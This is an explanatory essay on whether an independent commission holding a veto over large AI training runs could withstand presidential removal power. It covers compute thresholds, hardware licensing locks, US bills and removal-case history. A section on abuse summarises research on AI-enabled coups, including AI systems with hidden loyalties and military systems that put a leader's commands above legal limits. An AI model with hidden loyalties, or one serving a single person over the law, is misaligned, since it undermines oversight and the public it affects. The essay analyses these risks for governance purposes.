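# Independent commissions and a veto over large AI training runs: do removal protections hold against a president?

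## What a compute veto is and what is meant to make a commission independent

A training run is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the largest models, it uses thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months. A model's general abilities tend to improve with more computation, so some writers on AI policy want the law to forbid any run above a set size unless a public authority approves it. The power to withhold that approval is a compute veto ("compute" means computing power).

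Whoever holds a veto over large AI training runs decides who may build the most capable AI systems, so giving it to a head of government is a concern. The usual American way to limit a president's control is an independent commission, an agency led by several members who serve fixed terms and whom the president can dismiss only for stated reasons. How well this works depends on constitutional law and political practice. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which most such commissions relied, but left the Federal Reserve's removal protection in place.

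### Why regulate the hardware

Chips are easier to regulate than data, algorithms and finished models, which anyone can copy easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. A large cluster is detectable because it needs a big data centre and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller or a government can physically keep them from a particular user. The amount of computing a cluster does can be measured. The supply chain is also concentrated, since a few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

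The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes this total from FLOP per second, which measures the speed of the cluster. For example, a cluster that sustains 10²⁰ FLOP per second for 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, completes a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A FLOP threshold is a total above which some legal consequence follows.

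A compute threshold can trigger requirements without giving a regulator a veto, and none of the three examples below makes developers get permission before starting a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the developer must then assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 made developers report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (2026) also lists an emerging British code of practice, which has comparable benchmarks but no statutory force.

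Proposals go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight of them, distinguishes strict thresholds, above which a training run is illegal, from regulated thresholds, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Only four of the eight give numbers, and the strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. For comparison, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry's use of computing power, puts the largest known run at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

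| Training compute (FLOP) | What sits at that level |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk (in force) |
| 10²⁶ | US Executive Order 14110: duty to report (revoked) |
| 4.6×10²⁶ | Grok-3, from the developer xAI (estimate) |
| 5×10²⁶ | Grok 4, also from xAI, the largest known run (estimate) |
| 10²⁷ | Highest strict limit among the surveyed proposals |

The European threshold is one-fiftieth of the compute used in the largest known training run. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above it. Many of these classifications are uncertain because the developers had published too little to calculate training compute directly, so Epoch estimated it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

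Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. At that pace, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP should have come within half a year of Grok 4, a 2025 model, but in September 2026 Grok 4 was still the largest run Epoch knew of. Secrecy is probably a better explanation than a halt in growth. Either way, a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes letting regulators revise thresholds fast, as the European Commission can under the AI Act without a full vote of the Parliament. But whoever can change the threshold can decide who needs permission, so a commission that controls licences has only partial control over training runs if the president controls the threshold.

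Developers can also avoid crossing a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to do this, citing the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model after training, or using unusually large amounts of computation when the model is in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the jurisdictions it examined rely on figures the developers report themselves. A reporting requirement can still work despite some of these problems, but a veto gives a developer that has been refused a much stronger motive to exploit them.

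### A licence or a lock

A veto can be a law that forbids training runs above the threshold without a licence, with courts punishing anyone who goes ahead anyway. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes such a regime, in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. The law doesn't physically stop a run, so someone has to notice the run and take the developer to court.

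Alternatively, the data centre needs the authority's consent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would refuse a very large run without a cryptographic licence, which the authority grants after an audit, or even refuse any run that the authority has not individually signed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a key unlocks a certain number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key. This is still a plan, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates approval of individual workloads as moderately feasible within two to five years. It also warns that the verifier might need substantial access to a developer's algorithms, and doubts that existing hardware could resist tampering.

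If the Justice Department declines to prosecute, a licence requirement does little to stop a training run the commission has refused. A lock on the chips doesn't depend on prosecutors, but if its keys expire, everyone's training stops when the authority stops issuing new ones, even if it has made no decision. The lock builds that default into the chips, whereas a licensing statute has the same effect on paper only if it treats an application as refused when the commission cannot decide.

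*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also argues that if the devices enforce one set of rules for everybody, whoever writes the rules cannot easily single out one company. Discretionary licences remove that safeguard because their purpose is to treat particular actors differently. A veto over individual runs is discretionary in the same way.

### Two directions of abuse

A head of government might care which training runs go ahead because AI could help a small group seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names three things that could make this possible: systems loyal only to an institution's leaders, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Rulers have long depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automating the security forces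 would weaken that check. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter version of the coup argument, describes a head of state pressing for military systems that put his commands first despite legal limits. No one has yet held a compute veto, so all of this is reasoning about mechanisms. Still, even Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, list concentration of power among its risks.

A president could misuse the veto through wrongful approval, which means getting the commission to approve a run it ought to refuse. For example, a company friendly to the president might want to train a model for the security services and prefer to skip the safety tests. The commission guards against wrongful approval if its members can refuse the president without losing their jobs.

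The president could also want a rival's run stopped because the rival's owner finances the opposition, or because a second frontier developer would end his own side's exclusive access to frontier AI. Blocking it for either reason would be a wrongful refusal, and the commission's members would need the courage to approve the run.

A president who can replace members at will can try to block a rival's training run or get a friend's approved by choosing people who will vote his way. A president who can only empty seats has less control, because a commission without a quorum (the minimum number of members it needs to act) leaves both runs to the default rule. Both are blocked if that rule forbids undecided runs, and both go ahead if it permits them. To abuse the veto selectively, a president needs either a working commission that obeys him or an official who makes exceptions.

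### What each protection does by itself

The standard design for an independent commission dates from 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. It had five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, who served staggered six-year terms and whom the president could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Datla and Revesz write in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (2013) that the original aim was expert and impartial decisions, and that the idea of using such commissions to guard against presidential power came in the 1930s. That history may explain why several of these features restrain a determined president less than one would expect.

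When a commission has several members, pressuring one of them or appointing a new one usually won't change its decisions. Members can also dissent, and a published dissent can alert a court. The chair is the weak point, because presidents can usually choose the chair from among the members and demote him or her at will, and most chairs run the staff and the agenda. In a licensing body, control of the agenda might be enough to delay a rival's application.

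A fixed term alone does not forbid dismissal. It does require a president to go back to the Senate to keep an official beyond the term, and it makes an early dismissal more conspicuous. If the term outlasts the president's time in office, he also cannot influence the official by promising reappointment. Staggered terms prevent a new president from filling every seat at once, but only if there are several seats and members serve out their terms, which Datla and Revesz say they generally do not. A president who can dismiss members at will does not have to wait for their terms to expire to get a majority.

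Limits on party membership stop a president from filling every vacancy with members of his own party. There is some evidence that they work. Datla and Revesz cite an unpublished study by Daniel Ho, covering only nine agencies, in which a commissioner's party strongly predicted his or her votes even after Ho controlled for the appointing president's party. But the limits also lengthen vacancies. On a five-member commission with a quorum of three and one seat already empty, the president has little reason to nominate anyone when another member leaves and the seat must go to the other party. After one more departure, the commission cannot act.

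For-cause protection is the only feature that directly restricts dismissal. It makes dismissing a member politically riskier and gives the member grounds to sue. Its strength depends on the wording. A bare "good cause" clause protects least, the 1887 formula protects more, and Congress has occasionally gone further by requiring willful misconduct. When Datla and Revesz wrote, the scope of the 1887 formula was unclear because the Supreme Court had never defined its terms. Some scholars thought a long run of foolish policy choices might be enough to justify removal.

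None of this protects a commission's budget. The Federal Trade Commission once objected that the president's central budget process gave the executive policy control "through the power of the purse". A separate source of income, such as fees, would prevent a president from cutting off funds to a commission that he cannot dismiss. A commission that refuses a licence would also want its own lawyers, because most agencies depend on the Justice Department to represent them in court. Margaret Lemos, cited by Datla and Revesz, found some conflict between an agency and the Solicitor General, the government's advocate before the Supreme Court, in roughly 27% of the Court's cases that depended on an agency's reading of a statute.

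Datla and Revesz checked the statutes of 81 federal agencies for seven features that might mark an agency as independent: removal protection, fixed terms, several members, party balance, and authority over litigation, over budgets and communication with Congress, and over adjudication. They found that no single feature did. Only 23 agencies had an explicit removal clause, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which nearly everyone treats as independent, was not among them. Four of the 23 had a single head, and the Federal Reserve had no party limit. Fixed terms come closest to a common trait, since all 23 had them, but so did the National Endowment for the Arts.

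Datla and Revesz concluded that agencies lie along a continuum, and that a president may do to any of them whatever he could do to an ordinary department unless a statute forbids it. A statute creating a compute commission would therefore need to state every protection explicitly, because a court that follows this reasoning will not infer one from another. Their survey compares legal texts, so it cannot show how much each feature restrains a president in practice, and scholars disagree about that. Datla and Revesz cite Aziz Huq, who argues that the power to remove officials gives a president less additional control the more an agency is insulated in other ways. The full title of *Removal*, an article by Rao (2014), describes that power as "necessary and sufficient" for presidential control. If Rao is right, a commission that loses its removal clause has lost nearly all its independence, though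 its other protections would still be worth having if Huq is right.

### The clauses in Article II

Congress can put a removal clause into a statute, but the clause must also survive Article II. The Vesting Clause gives "the executive Power" to a single president, and the Take Care Clause requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 case about the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court reasoned from these two clauses that the Constitution sets up a hierarchy under one person. How far down that hierarchy the president can dismiss officials depends partly on their rank. Principal officers, such as commissioners, are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and have no superior below him. Inferior officers work under someone else's direction, and Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department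 appoint them. The official who signs a commission's instructions with a cryptographic key would probably be an inferior officer, and the Court has historically treated limits on dismissing inferior officers as a separate question.

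## Proposals to license large AI training runs through a public body

Since 2023 the head of OpenAI and several US senators have proposed public bodies to oversee advanced AI. Two of these proposals are outlines that would require developers of powerful models to get a licence. Three others are fully drafted bills, but none would let anyone refuse permission for a training run. Two of the bills would regulate the release of finished models and put a government department in charge. The third would create a five-member commission, but for online platforms.

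### The licensing outlines of 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that the agency could be American or global. Senators of both parties supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

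An "effort" presumably includes a training run, so an agency that could refuse the licence would hold a compute veto. But Altman defined the licensing threshold by capabilities, which nobody knows for certain before a model is trained. An agency deciding beforehand would have to forecast them, probably from the amount of computation planned. Altman did not specify who would lead the agency or whether a president could dismiss them. By May 2025 he was instead asking Congress for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.

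Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that had heard Altman. In September 2023 they announced a framework for an AI law. Its first element was a licensing regime run by an "independent oversight body", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies would need a licence to develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *Oversight of AI* that the body could also audit applicants.

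A licence to develop a model would cover its training if the developer had to hold the licence before the run began. That makes the framework the closest of the five proposals to a compute veto held by an independent body. It is also broader, because it covers facial-recognition models, which can be small, and a body that licenses small models has power over many more companies.

It is unclear how the body would have been made independent, including how many members it would have had, how long they would have served, and whether the president would have needed a reason to dismiss them. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. The AI testing bill that the same two senators introduced in 2025 contained neither a licence nor an independent body.

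### A commission without a licence

Senator Michael Bennet first introduced a bill to create a digital platform commission in 2022 and reintroduced it two days after Altman's hearing, with more explicit coverage of AI, Axios (2023) reported. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, which he introduced with Senator Peter Welch, would create a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission. The president would appoint the members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent and choose the chair. The bill has no removal clause. If a court followed Datla and Revesz and refused to infer removal protection from the bill's other protections, the president could dismiss any commissioner at will.

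Some of the bill's other protections are weaker than they look. No more than three of the five commissioners may belong to one party, but a president could fill three seats with members of his own party and leave the other two empty. Those three could still exercise all the commission's powers, because three is a quorum and vacancies do not limit what the remaining members can do. The bill also does not stagger the commissioners' terms, though it does stagger those of the Code Council, an 18-member group that would draft technical standards. If the first five commissioners took office together, their terms would end together, and one president could replace them all without dismissing anyone.

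Other clauses would also help protect the commission's independence. A commissioner whose term has expired may stay until a successor takes office, so a president could not empty seats just by nominating no one. The commission could sue in its own name to enforce its orders, without waiting for the Justice Department. It could also collect information from companies even if the White House budget office objected under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which lets that office veto government questionnaires. Its money would still come from Congress. The bill authorises appropriations of $100 million for the first year and $500 million a year from 2027.

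None of this would give the commission control over training. Its jurisdiction covers online services that connect users with each other or with sellers, or that offer their own goods and services, including content generated by algorithms. A chatbot would probably count. The commission could write rules for these services, order companies to stop breaking them, and impose penalties of up to 15% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. But a company would not need the commission's permission to train a model that it has not yet offered to anyone.

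A licensing statute could copy one provision of the bill, which lets a platform petition for exemption from a rule. The petition fails automatically if the commission has not granted it within 18 months, or 21 if the commission extends the deadline, so the rule stays in force if the commission does nothing. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB1671*.

### Two bills that put a department in charge

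In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It covers models that are available to people in the United States, were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and are either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cyber operations. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety would make the decisions. The president would appoint this official with the Senate's consent, and the official would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. Up to 50 of the office's staff would also fall outside the civil-service rules on hiring and removal.

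The Under Secretary could review a model before its release and would have 90 days to finish. If the review found that the developer had done too little about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment. Anyone who knowingly deployed the model anyway would face up to ten years in prison. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who could confirm or change the decision as he or she "considers appropriate".

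The office of Senator King, one of the sponsors, compared these evaluations to CFIUS, the interagency committee that vets foreign investments in American companies. The law behind CFIUS gives the president the final power to block a deal.

A president who wanted a dangerous model released would mostly need the Under Secretary to do nothing. Reviews are optional, and the criminal ban applies only to models that the Under Secretary has prohibited. A developer who had run the required tests and given notice could therefore release a model that no official had examined. The Under Secretary must explain a prohibition to the developer, but does not have to explain to anyone why a model was allowed. Congress would receive yearly statistics on reviews and their outcomes, but these need not show why a particular model was not reviewed.

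Blocking a rival's model would be harder, because the Under Secretary would have to base the prohibition on one of the five listed risks, and the company could probably challenge it in court under general administrative law. The bill itself mentions only an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can also dismiss.

The bill regulates training only indirectly. During training and data preparation, developers would have to follow the Under Secretary's standards for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws. Breaking those standards could cost up to $1 million a day. Owners of data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations per second would have to report the location of each one, so any later licensing body would know where to look for large runs. But the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could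 train a model of any size and use it internally without a review. The bill therefore doesn't cover one of the cases that worry Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which a few people inside a company have exclusive access to its most dangerous capabilities.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and supply code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy a system until they complied, and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. The Secretary could not refuse a system because it did badly in the tests.

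The bill postpones the question of licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements, monitoring of AI hardware and, if necessary, a new agency. The first official proposal for who should license AI would therefore come from a member of the president's cabinet. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

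A president might still gain a partial veto through the testing programme. The Secretary can request whatever material is "necessary to carry out the program", and a developer cannot legally deploy a system until it has supplied that material. A compliant Secretary could keep a rival's system off the market by repeatedly requesting more material, at least until a court intervened.

The weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, are a separate problem because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. If the Energy Department collected weights from every frontier developer, the government would hold all their models in one place, under one official whom the president can dismiss. The bill doesn't restrict what else the government may do with the weights.

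Both bills limit the president's control over thresholds quite well. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. Under the 2024 bill, the Secretary of Commerce could only recommend changes to Congress. A president therefore could not exempt a friendly developer simply by raising the threshold. But relying on Congress would also make the threshold slow to adapt, and the largest training runs have been growing several-fold a year.

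Neither bill has become law. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, lists the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* as defunct. Hawley's 2025 bill was referred to committee the day he introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action.

| Proposal | Who decides | Members and term | Removal clause | What the body could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony (2023) | A new agency, American or global | Not specified | Not specified | Unlicensed "efforts", probably including training |
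| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | An independent oversight body | Unclear | Unclear | Unlicensed development, probably including training |
| Digital Platform Commission Act (2023) | A commission | Five members, five years | None | Platforms' breaches of its rules, but not training |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | One official, no fixed term | None | Release |
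| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | The Secretary of Energy | One official, no fixed term | None | Release by developers who do not comply with the testing programme |

None of the five proposals is known to combine a veto over training with for-cause removal protection. A drafter could combine the two by giving a commission like Bennet's the licensing power in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and adding the removal clause from the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. The result would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, though, the removal clause would probably not survive in court.

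### The research case for dividing control

Researchers have thought more than the drafters of these bills about who should hold the power. Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control, under which the chips would start a risky training run only after several parties had consented. They compare this to permissive action links, the locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. They present multiparty control as an idea to explore, since it depends on hardware that engineers have yet to develop, and they leave open which institutions' consent should be required. They do recommend that any control over compute come with substantive and procedural safeguards.

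The number of parties that must consent affects the two kinds of abuse in opposite ways. Suppose there are *n* keyholders and a run needs the consent of *m* of them. A president who wants a wrongful approval has to win over *m* keyholders. To get a wrongful refusal, he has to win over *n* − *m* + 1, because that leaves too few to approve. The numbers for five keyholders are:

| Consents needed, out of five | Keyholders needed to force an approval | Keyholders needed to force a refusal |
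|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring unanimity protects best against a reckless run, but it also lets one compliant keyholder block a training run by any rival of the president. Changing *m* to make one abuse harder always makes the other easier. To make both harder, a designer has to add keyholders or make each of them harder to influence. Having nine keyholders decide by simple majority would raise the number of compliant keyholders needed for either abuse to five.

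This arithmetic applies only if the keyholders decide separately. If one president can dismiss all five and appoint their replacements, they are closer to a single keyholder, whatever the voting rule. Multiparty control is therefore stronger than a commission if the parties have no common superior. For example, a federal regulator, an official appointed by Congress and a foreign government could each hold a key. But a federal statute that gave a key to an official outside the president's control would raise its own constitutional problem, and a foreign government could use its key to hold back American developers.

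Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned more with access to AI than with permission to train it. They want developers to share their capabilities with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has exclusive access. They think governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. They also want a rule that no single person may direct enough AI systems to seize power. They advise against merging AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

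A compute veto only partly fits this advice. It could stop a run intended to produce a model with hidden loyalties, provided the authority knew of the plan. But each wrongful refusal would leave fewer developers at the frontier, and if only one remained, whoever controlled it would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues want to prevent. On their reasoning, a licensing body ought to worry at least as much about refusing too many applicants as about approving a bad one. The 2024 bill does a little to address this concern, since its opening statement of Congress's views says that new requirements should not bar new entrants. But the statement is not binding, and neither the 2024 bill nor the 2025 one requires officials to keep several developers in business.

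These ideas differ from a for-cause removal clause, which protects particular people from one form of pressure. Multiparty control would divide the decision among several parties, while Davidson and colleagues would mainly divide the AI systems. Both kinds of division could still constrain a president if the clause fails in court, as long as he does not control every party involved.

### Federal policy in October 2026

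In early October 2026 the federal government was relying on voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is mostly a new name for AI. An executive order issued the same day told agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). Because the accord is voluntary, a company would break no law by starting a training run against its auditor's advice.

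On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it with Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The group has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play in overseeing it, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

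The task force is a coordinating group inside the executive branch that answers to the White House. The president chose its leaders, and the announcement set no fixed terms for them. One of those leaders, Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which was the original example of a commission that the president could not control through dismissals.

The task force also has no licensing power. Its charter directs it to review how the government learns of AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend better responses under existing authorities, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. A general licence requirement for training runs would need a new statute. The task force could recommend one, but that seems unlikely because the charter warns against overregulation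 and Clayton opposes a pause in developing more advanced models. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that he rejected a pause on 30 September. He argued that other countries would keep developing the technology while the United States paused, and that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with the harms.

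## From the Federal Trade Commission to the consumer bureau: the removal cases of 1926 to 2021

If Congress let a commission license training runs and protected its members from dismissal, the first member a president dismissed anyway would probably sue. A court would then have to decide whether Congress may protect such an official at all. The Constitution sets out how a president appoints senior officials but, apart from impeachment, has no provision for removing them, so the Supreme Court has developed the rules case by case. It sided with the president in 1926, gave Congress wide latitude to restrict removals in 1935, took much of that latitude back between 2010 and 2021, and overruled the central precedent in 2026.

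### A postmaster in Portland

In July 1917 President Woodrow Wilson appointed Frank Myers postmaster of Portland, Oregon, for four years. The Senate had consented to the appointment, and an 1876 law required its consent to a dismissal too. In January 1920 the administration asked Myers to resign. He refused, and in February the Postmaster General dismissed him on Wilson's instructions without consulting the Senate. The reason for the dismissal is no longer known. Myers sued for his unpaid salary, $8,838.71, and after he died his estate continued the case.

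The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Myers v. United States* (1926), by six votes to three according to Ballotpedia's *Myers v. United States*. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that executive power is the power to carry out the laws, and that no president can do this alone, so the president must be able to choose subordinates and remove those he can no longer be responsible for. Taft also relied heavily on a 1789 vote in the First Congress, though historians dispute what the vote meant.

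Taft argued that the Senate's constitutional role in appointments did not entitle it to a say in dismissals, because the two differ in practice. A president whose nominee the Senate rejects can usually find another good candidate, but one who cannot dismiss an official has to keep working with that person. The president is also likely to know an official's failings better than the senators do. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in dissent that because Congress can create an office and abolish it, it can also decide who has the power to remove the person holding it, as Teaching American History's *Myers v. US* summarises his view.

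Taft's reasoning was much broader than the dispute in front of him. The 1876 act gave the Senate a share in the decision to dismiss, whereas a for-cause clause leaves the decision with the president and limits his reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that *Myers* did not address for-cause clauses, although its language made them look suspect. A compute statute that required the Senate's consent to dismiss a commissioner would have conflicted with *Myers*, but one that only listed permissible reasons for dismissal might not have.

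Taft's opinion accepted that some officials decide questions affecting individuals after a hearing, and that a president may not properly influence such a decision in a particular case. But the Supreme Court held that once the official had decided, the president could treat the decision as a reason for dismissal, on the ground that the official had not used his discretion wisely. Under this rule, a president could not tell the members of a compute commission how to rule on a rival's license application, but could dismiss them the day after they granted it. Members who knew this would probably rule as the president wanted without being told.

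### Roosevelt and the trade commissioner

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to prevent unfair methods of competition. Its five members served seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party. To stagger the terms, the statute gave the first five members three, four, five, six and seven years. The commissioners chose their own chair until later law gave that power to the president. The removal clause copied the three grounds for dismissal in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887.

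William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, disliked much of its work. In 1931 he publicly called the commission "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury", and later that year President Herbert Hoover nominated him for another term, due to end in September 1938. Franklin Roosevelt, who became president in 1933, asked him to resign. Roosevelt made no complaint about Humphrey's conduct and said only that he wanted "personnel of my own selection". In a second letter, he wrote that their minds did not "go along together" on the commission's policies. Humphrey refused to resign, and Roosevelt dismissed him in one sentence in October 1933. Humphrey insisted that he was still a commissioner until he died four months later, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

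Roosevelt had plainly dismissed Humphrey over policy, so *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) involved no dispute about whether the president had good enough cause. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the statute forbade dismissal for reasons other than those it listed and, if so, whether the statute was constitutional.

On the first question, the government had a precedent on its side. In *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903) the Court had considered the same three grounds in a statute about customs appraisers and held that the president could still dismiss an appraiser for other reasons. That statute set no term of office, so if the three grounds had been the only ones, an appraiser who behaved himself would have kept the job for life. The Court would not believe that Congress had meant to do something so unusual without saying so. FTC commissioners did have fixed terms, so the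 Court read their clause as limiting removal to the three grounds. For a drafter, then, the term and the removal clause support each other. In 1908 Congress protected the appraisers more directly by adding that the president could dismiss them for "no other" cause.

On the constitutional question, Justice George Sutherland confined *Myers* to "purely executive officers" such as postmasters and argued that the FTC was different. Congress had banned "unfair methods of competition" in general terms, and the commission acted partly "quasi-legislatively" and partly "quasi-judicially" when it worked out what the ban covered and applied it to companies. It also investigated industries so that Congress could legislate, and a court hearing an antitrust suit could ask it to draft a remedy. Because the commission was doing work for Congress and the courts, Sutherland reasoned, the president had no more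 right to control it than to control them. He also argued that nobody can rely on an official to stay independent of a person who can dismiss him at will, which is still the best short case for removal protection.

The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Stanley Reed, had attacked these labels before the Court adopted them. He pointed out that heads of ordinary departments also report to Congress, and that departments routinely decide individual disputes about immigration, customs duties, pensions and public land. Everyone agreed after *Myers* that the president could dismiss a department head, and Sutherland never gave a good answer to why the same kind of work should protect a commissioner from dismissal. The statute even let the president direct the FTC to investigate alleged antitrust violations, which Sutherland treated as a side issue in a footnote. He put more weight on the consequences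 of Reed's argument. Reed had conceded that it would also let presidents dismiss members of the Interstate Commerce Commission and judges of the Court of Claims at will.

All nine justices agreed on the result in *Humphrey's Executor*, but they admitted that they had settled only the cases of the postmaster and the trade commissioner, and that a "field of doubt" lay between them. For the next fifty years, courts mostly resolved the doubt in favour of Congress. The Congressional Research Service describes them as applying the decision broadly to boards with quasi-legislative or quasi-judicial functions.

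### Protection that Congress never wrote down

President Dwight Eisenhower also wanted his own people in office, and in 1953 he dismissed Myron Wiener, a Truman appointee, from the War Claims Commission. This temporary three-member body compensated people whom the enemy had imprisoned or interned during the Second World War. The commission's statute had no provision on removal. Wiener sued for his salary and won unanimously in *Wiener v. United States* (1958).

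Justice Felix Frankfurter based his reasoning on the commission's task, which was to decide claims according to law, with its decisions final. Congress could have given the job to a court or to an official who took orders from the president, but it chose a tribunal. Frankfurter concluded that Congress could not have wanted members to decide claims while fearing dismissal by a president who simply preferred others. The Supreme Court later played down the case in *Trump v. Slaughter*, noting that the opinion's constitutional discussion is one short paragraph and that the commission only adjudicated.

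*Wiener* shows that a court may occasionally find removal protection where Datla and Revesz would find none. Senator Bennet's bill for a platform commission has no removal clause, and *Wiener* would not have helped that commission much, because it would also write rules and impose penalties. A panel that only heard appeals over refused training licences would have had a much better claim to protection.

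All three lawsuits were about back pay. Humphrey had died by the time his side won, and Wiener's commission no longer existed. A president who unlawfully dismissed a commissioner therefore risked a bill for the salary, while his chosen replacement could keep voting. Who holds the vote matters far more than who is owed a salary when a commission is deciding whether a particular training run may start this month.

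### The independent counsel and footnote 28

By the 1980s, the Court's own opinions had weakened the 1935 distinction between executive power and "quasi-legislative" or "quasi-judicial" power. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which concerned the commission that enforces election-finance law, the Court treated bringing a lawsuit to enforce the law as a job for the executive branch. In a footnote to *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it said the same of regulating private conduct under authority that Congress has delegated. Neither case was about removal, but if suing companies and writing rules for them are both executive, very little of a regulator's work is quasi-legislative or quasi-judicial.

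*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned removal protection for a prosecutor. After the Watergate scandal, Congress had provided for independent counsels, prosecutors who investigate high officials in the president's administration. A panel of judges appointed each counsel at the attorney general's request, and only the attorney general could dismiss one, and only for "good cause" or incapacity. One counsel, Alexia Morrison, was investigating whether Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official, had misled Congress. Olson resisted her subpoena and argued that her office was unconstitutional. Prosecution is clearly an executive function, so he should have won under the 1935 categories.

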